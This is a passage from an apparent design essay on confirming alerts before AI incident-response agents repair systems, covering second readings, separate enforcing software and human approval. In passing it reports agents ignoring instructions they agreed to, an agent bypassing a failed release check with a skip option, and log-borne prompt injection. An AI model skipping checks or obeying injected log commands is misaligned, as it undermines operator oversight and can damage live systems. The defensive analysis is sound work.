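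| Deadlines scaled to severity | Adapt | The deadline should depend on how fast the harm is growing | Weak: expert judgment | E0 |
| Read-back of critical messages | Adapt | Software does not mishear, but an agent can name the wrong target | Long-standing practice | E0 |
| Remeasurement after treatment | Adopt | A repair can fail, or clear the alert and leave the fault | Weak: guidelines and cases | E1 for benefit, E3 for use at Google |

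None of these practices has E4 evidence, so the decisions rest mostly on how the errors arise.

The case for two identifiers is strong despite its low grade, because the check takes little time and the mistakes it guards against do happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Outdated documentation can also mislead an agent. A platform engineer on the panel in InfoQ's *AI-Powered SRE for Autonomous Incident Response* warns that an agent may blame a group of machines that the company shut down three years ago but never removed from its documents.

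The one exception for reruns is a query that fails to run, which the agent should try once more.

Read-back needs the most change. When a laboratory phones a critical result to a ward, the person who answers repeats it so that the caller can correct a misheard number. An agent's command arrives exactly as the agent wrote it, but may name the wrong database. Before running a command, the software should therefore return the target's permanent identifier, its environment and the exact change, and compare them with the incident. *Spike-Killer* (2026), which describes an AI-assisted workflow for repairing a slow Windows computer, adds a second comparison after the change, between the new setting and the one requested.

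Together, these decisions give eight rules:

1. Notify an engineer at once and save the current readings.
2. Confirm the target by its permanent identifier and its environment. Stop if they disagree.
3. Attach to each reading its age, its source and any known fault in the monitor.
4. Compare the reading with the same software version at the same time of day.
5. Before any repair, get a second reading that the suspected error could not have produced.
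6. Skip rule 5 only for listed actions that are quick to reverse and do little harm, and only when the second reading would arrive too late.
7. Repeat the decisive checks immediately before making the change, and make one change at a time.
8. Afterwards, measure the service under normal traffic until it meets a limit set in advance.

### One alert with two possible causes

In a hypothetical online shop, a monitor reports at 03:00:00 that the main database has stopped responding. The shop keeps a copy of the database in another building and makes a backup every night. The repair agent can restart the connection pool (the group of open database connections that the shop's programs share), switch to the copy, or rebuild the database from the backup.

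The agent has tests of the kinds described earlier. It can place a test order from another company's network. It can also log in to the database directly, over a network path the monitor does not use, then write a record and read it back. As a control, it can run the same login test on a different database that is working normally.

| Action | Harm if the alert is false | Evidence the agent needs | Who decides |
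|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the connection pool | A few seconds of failed requests | The test order fails, but the direct login works | Agent |
| Fail over to the copy | A minute without orders, slow service, and perhaps a few lost orders | The test order and direct login fail, the control works, the cloud provider's record shows that the machine has stopped, and the copy is up to date | Agent if all the evidence agrees, otherwise an engineer |
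| Rebuild from the backup | Ten hours without service and the loss of every order since the backup | Neither the database nor the copy can return known records, and the backup works on a separate machine | Engineer |

A failed login is good evidence only if the control works. *Diviner* (2026), a study of how engineers investigate incidents in a large computer system, counts an empty result as evidence only if the query ran successfully with the right target, time range and permissions. A query that times out does not show that anything is missing.

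The agent starts the same way whatever the cause:

| Time | If the database has failed | If only the monitor has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00:00 | The alert arrives. The agent notifies an engineer and saves the readings. | The same |
| 03:00:02 | It confirms the database's identifier and that this is the live system. | The same |
| 03:00:05 | It sends all three tests. | The same |
| 03:00:15 | The test order and direct login have failed. The control has worked. | All three tests have worked. |
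| 03:00:20 | The provider's record shows that the machine stopped at 02:59:32. The copy has every change up to 02:59:31. | The provider's record shows that the machine is running. Customers placed 118 orders in the last minute, against a usual 120. |
| 03:00:25 | The agent requests a failover. Separate software repeats the decisive checks and blocks the old database from accepting changes. | The agent makes no repair. It marks the monitor's readings as unreliable. |
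| 03:00:30 | The failover starts. | It reports a probable monitor fault to the engineer. |
| 03:01:30 | The copy takes over, and a new test order works. | It keeps watching the order rate until someone repairs the monitor. |
| 03:11:30 | Errors and queues have stayed within their limits for ten minutes. The agent reports recovery. | The order rate is still normal. |

In a real outage, confirmation delays the failover by 30 seconds, so the shop is down for about two minutes instead of one and a half. If only the monitor has failed, the check prevents a needless failover. If a needless failover does as much harm as 50 minutes of lost service, then by the waiting rule a 30-second check is worthwhile unless the alert is more than about 99% certain to be correct.

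Human approval would take much longer. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, the head of ilert, which sells incident-response software, says his more mature customers usually acknowledge an alert within two minutes and may need another two to reach a computer. If the engineer had to approve the failover, it could not start before about 03:04. The operator can avoid that wait by approving in advance any failover for which all the evidence agrees.

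The agent should respond differently when the evidence is mixed. If the test order fails but the direct login works, the database is running but the shop's programs cannot reach it, so the agent restarts the connection pool. If both fail but the provider's record shows a running machine under heavy load, the database may be overloaded, as GitHub's was in 2012, and the agent should call the engineer instead of failing over. If the control fails, the agent cannot trust its own tests and should also ask for help.

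The agent does not rebuild the database in either version of the incident. Even if both databases were damaged, waiting four minutes for an engineer would add less than 1% to a ten-hour rebuild.

The software repeats the checks at 03:00:25 because conditions can change while the agent is deciding. For example, the database might have restarted by itself at 03:00:24. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes this kind of repeat check at the moment of the change, and distinguishes requests that lack evidence from requests whose evidence is out of date or belongs to the wrong target. An agent can deal with missing evidence by running another test, but it should stop if it finds a mismatch.

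### Leaving the rules to the agent or enforcing them

An operator can write these rules into the agent's instructions and trust the agent to follow them, or use separate software to block any repair that lacks the required evidence.

Yildiz makes a good case for trusting the agent with the investigation. His team began with more than a thousand lines of instructions and removed many of them as models improved. In one incident he describes, ilert tightened its network rules after a security test and accidentally cut off a program from its database. He argues that no written procedure would have covered that sequence, but an agent could find it by following the evidence. A fixed list of tests may likewise omit the one needed for a new kind of failure.

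But Yildiz doesn't extend that trust to repairs. ilert keeps a person in the loop and advises customers to give the agent read-only access. For more independent agents, he expects to add fixed checks for destructive commands.

There is also evidence that agents skip procedures they have agreed to follow. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models to open each file individually. None did so in any session under ordinary conditions, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction ten times out of ten before ignoring it. When Shin removed the tools that allowed the shortcut, compliance rose to 75%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Opening files one by one may also have seemed pointless for the task, but a second reading may seem just as pointless to a repair agent when most alerts are true.

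In a case from Anthropic's incident log that is closer to repair work, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. Software separate from the agent can prevent this only if the agent cannot switch it off.

Enforcing rules can help agents finish their work. In some cases in the experiments in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), fixed checks raised the share of tasks that agents completed, because they blocked actions that would have damaged data without any error message. Agents also usually accept a refusal. In *AgentLTL* (2026), models that were warned about doing steps in the wrong order repeated the blocked request less than 1.1% of the time, though the warnings added about six tool calls for one model and ten for another.

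*The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of test runs, but the agents often ran out of turns before producing an acceptable plan. During an outage, a blocked agent therefore needs a quick way to reach an engineer who can override the block.

The checks can also be wrong. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that examines commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but rejected 10.0% of valid ones. Its simplest checks, such as whether the command's syntax was correct and the program it named existed, caught half of the errors without rejecting any valid command. An operator could start with similar checks, such as whether the database named in the request exists and is the one in the alert.

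It is probably best to let the agent choose how to investigate and have separate software decide whether the agent has enough evidence for each repair. That software must obtain the decisive readings itself, because if it relies on the agent's statement that a test order failed, the agent is still enforcing its own rule.

Anthropic's automated check for its coding agent lacks this access. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its queries. As a result, the agent's explanations cannot lead it to approve a bad command, and harmful text in a query result cannot reach it. But Anthropic acknowledges that the check cannot determine whether the agent found a job's identifier in a query or made it up. For the same reason, a check like this could not determine whether the shop's database had failed. Google's gateway already examines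 the state of the live system, so it would be a more suitable place to require a second reading.

### Approval without checking

Operators often rely on an engineer to catch a mistaken repair, but people tend to approve an agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission for its commands. At one point the researchers replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

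Anthropic sells the automated check. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so engineers protecting their company's database may be more careful than they were. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

In a randomised experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed actions one at a time approved 96 of 238 requests (40.3%) in which the agent went beyond its task. They refused about 60%, which is still poor but better than the 13.6% refused in Anthropic's study. One likely reason for the difference is that seven of the 18 actions in this experiment were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and people may stop looking for a problem that almost never appears.

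In an initial sample of 94 people, participants who first set four general permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action. An operator should not rely on sensible-looking rules until someone has tested whether they protect the system.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that oversight gets worse with practice, because people who mostly watch an automated system lose the skills they need to correct it. It recommends training and rotating reviewers to preserve those skills. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, by contrast, think it is counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills that cannot keep up with the number of changes, and want engineers to design safeguards instead. For the shop, this disagreement matters most for the rebuild, because an engineer who has never restored a database will struggle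 to judge whether the agent should restore one.

A clearer approval screen may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Asking users for approval less often would probably help more. Anthropic's users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Part of that gap may come from taste, because a user can dislike a safe plan. But users also see plans less often and have more to judge in each one.

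Automatic confirmation can cut the number of requests for approval. Without it, the 1,000 servers in the earlier example would produce 149 requests a day, 144 for false alerts and five for real failures. If a second reading ruled out 95% of the false alerts, engineers would receive about 12 requests a day, including the five for real failures. Each request should show the second reading alongside the agent's explanation, so that the engineer can check the explanation against it.

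Operators can also test the approvers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known bad requests to the queue, counting how many the approvers catch, and limiting how many requests each person handles. It also suggests recording how long approvers spend on each request and how often they refuse. Ten planted requests are too few to judge a team, because if the approvers caught eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from about 44% to 97%.

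### Testing the rules

An operator can test most of these rules on a copy of the system. Some tests should break the database, and others should cut the monitor's connection while the database keeps working. The tests should also include an overloaded database, a mislabelled one, and long periods with no faults. The operator should count needless repairs and missed repairs separately.

One test should cut off the agent's own telemetry. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) warns that an agent can keep running after it loses the ability to observe, and says that monitoring should not report such an agent as healthy. The shop's agent should detect the loss, stop making changes and call an engineer.

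Recordings of past incidents are useful for comparing models. ilert saves the queries and results from live investigations and replays them whenever it changes the agent. However, a recording contains only the results of queries made during the incident. If no one placed a test order then, the replay cannot show what the result would have been. A new check therefore needs a working copy of the system.

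To measure what a check contributes, the software should record the repair that the agent intends before the check runs. Engineers can then count how often the check changed the decision, and establish afterwards whether the change was right. The table gives invented results from 400 database alerts, 340 of them true:

| Check | Times used | Needless repairs stopped | Needed repairs held up | Delay | Decision |
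|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test order | 400 | 57 | 2 | 10 seconds | Keep |
| Second model reviews the diagnosis | 400 | 0 | 0 | 40 seconds | Remove |
| Engineer reviews a rebuild | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 minutes | Keep |

The second model and the engineer both changed nothing, but only the model has a long enough record to justify removal. If a check has run *n* times without changing a decision, the operator can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than about 3/*n* of them. Let *H* be the harm of one needless repair and *W* the average harm from the delay, both in minutes of lost service. The operator can then remove the check once

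3*H*/*n* < *W*.

For the second model, *H* is 50 minutes for a needless failover, so 3*H*/*n* is 150/400 minutes, or about 22 seconds. The 40-second delay does harm only when the alert is true, which makes *W* about 34 seconds. The check therefore loses more time than it could plausibly save. For the rebuild, *H* is 600 minutes and *W* is at most four, so the operator would need at least 450 uses without a change before dropping the engineer's review. No operator will rebuild its database that often, so the review should stay.

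The formula assumes that future alerts will resemble past ones. After removing a check, the operator can keep running it in the background on a small random share of alerts, without delaying repairs, and restore it if its results start to conflict with the agent's. Similarly, the Kaiser hospital monitored patient care after it stopped repeating critical results.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

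An agent's tests can change the system it is repairing, whereas a blood test rarely changes the patient. Each test login adds work to a database that may already be overloaded, and each test order could send someone a parcel unless the software cancels the order. Repairs can also trigger new alarms. When the agent restarts the connection pool, requests fail for a few seconds, and another agent may treat those failures as a new fault. Agents should label their tests and changes so that monitoring software can distinguish them from customer activity.

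Many copies of one agent can also make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 shops each use a copy, and each copy has a 1% chance of a needless failover each day. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more shops fail over needlessly on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all the errors come from one faulty monitor or one flaw in the model, there is a 1% chance each day that all 100 fail over together. Both cases average one needless failover a day, but only the shared error can overload the building that holds all the copies.

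Repair agents need a limit on how many systems they can repair at once, which hospital rules for confirming a result can omit for patients because a doctor's mistake usually affects one patient at a time. The design in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) restricts how many devices agents can affect at once and how often they can act. Software outside the agents has to enforce the limit across all copies, since each copy may have information only about its own repair. The limit will also slow necessary repairs in a disaster, so engineers must be able to raise it.

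If 100 unrelated databases seem to fail in the same second, the fault may be in the monitor or the shared network, so the agent should test both before repairing any database. A laboratory would similarly suspect its analyser if every patient's potassium rose on the same morning.

Hospitals also divide the work between people. The laboratory measures the potassium and the doctor decides on treatment, so each can question the other. A repair agent may choose the test, interpret the result and carry out the repair, so one wrong assumption can affect all three steps. Using separate software to enforce the confirmation rules restores some of that division.

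Unlike a blood sample, a log can contain instructions for the agent that reads it. Slides from a 2026 USENIX conference talk describe how an attacker can make an application write a malicious command into its log, which the agent then reads and carries out while investigating an incident. A log entry should therefore never be enough on its own to authorise a repair, even if it seems to confirm the alert.
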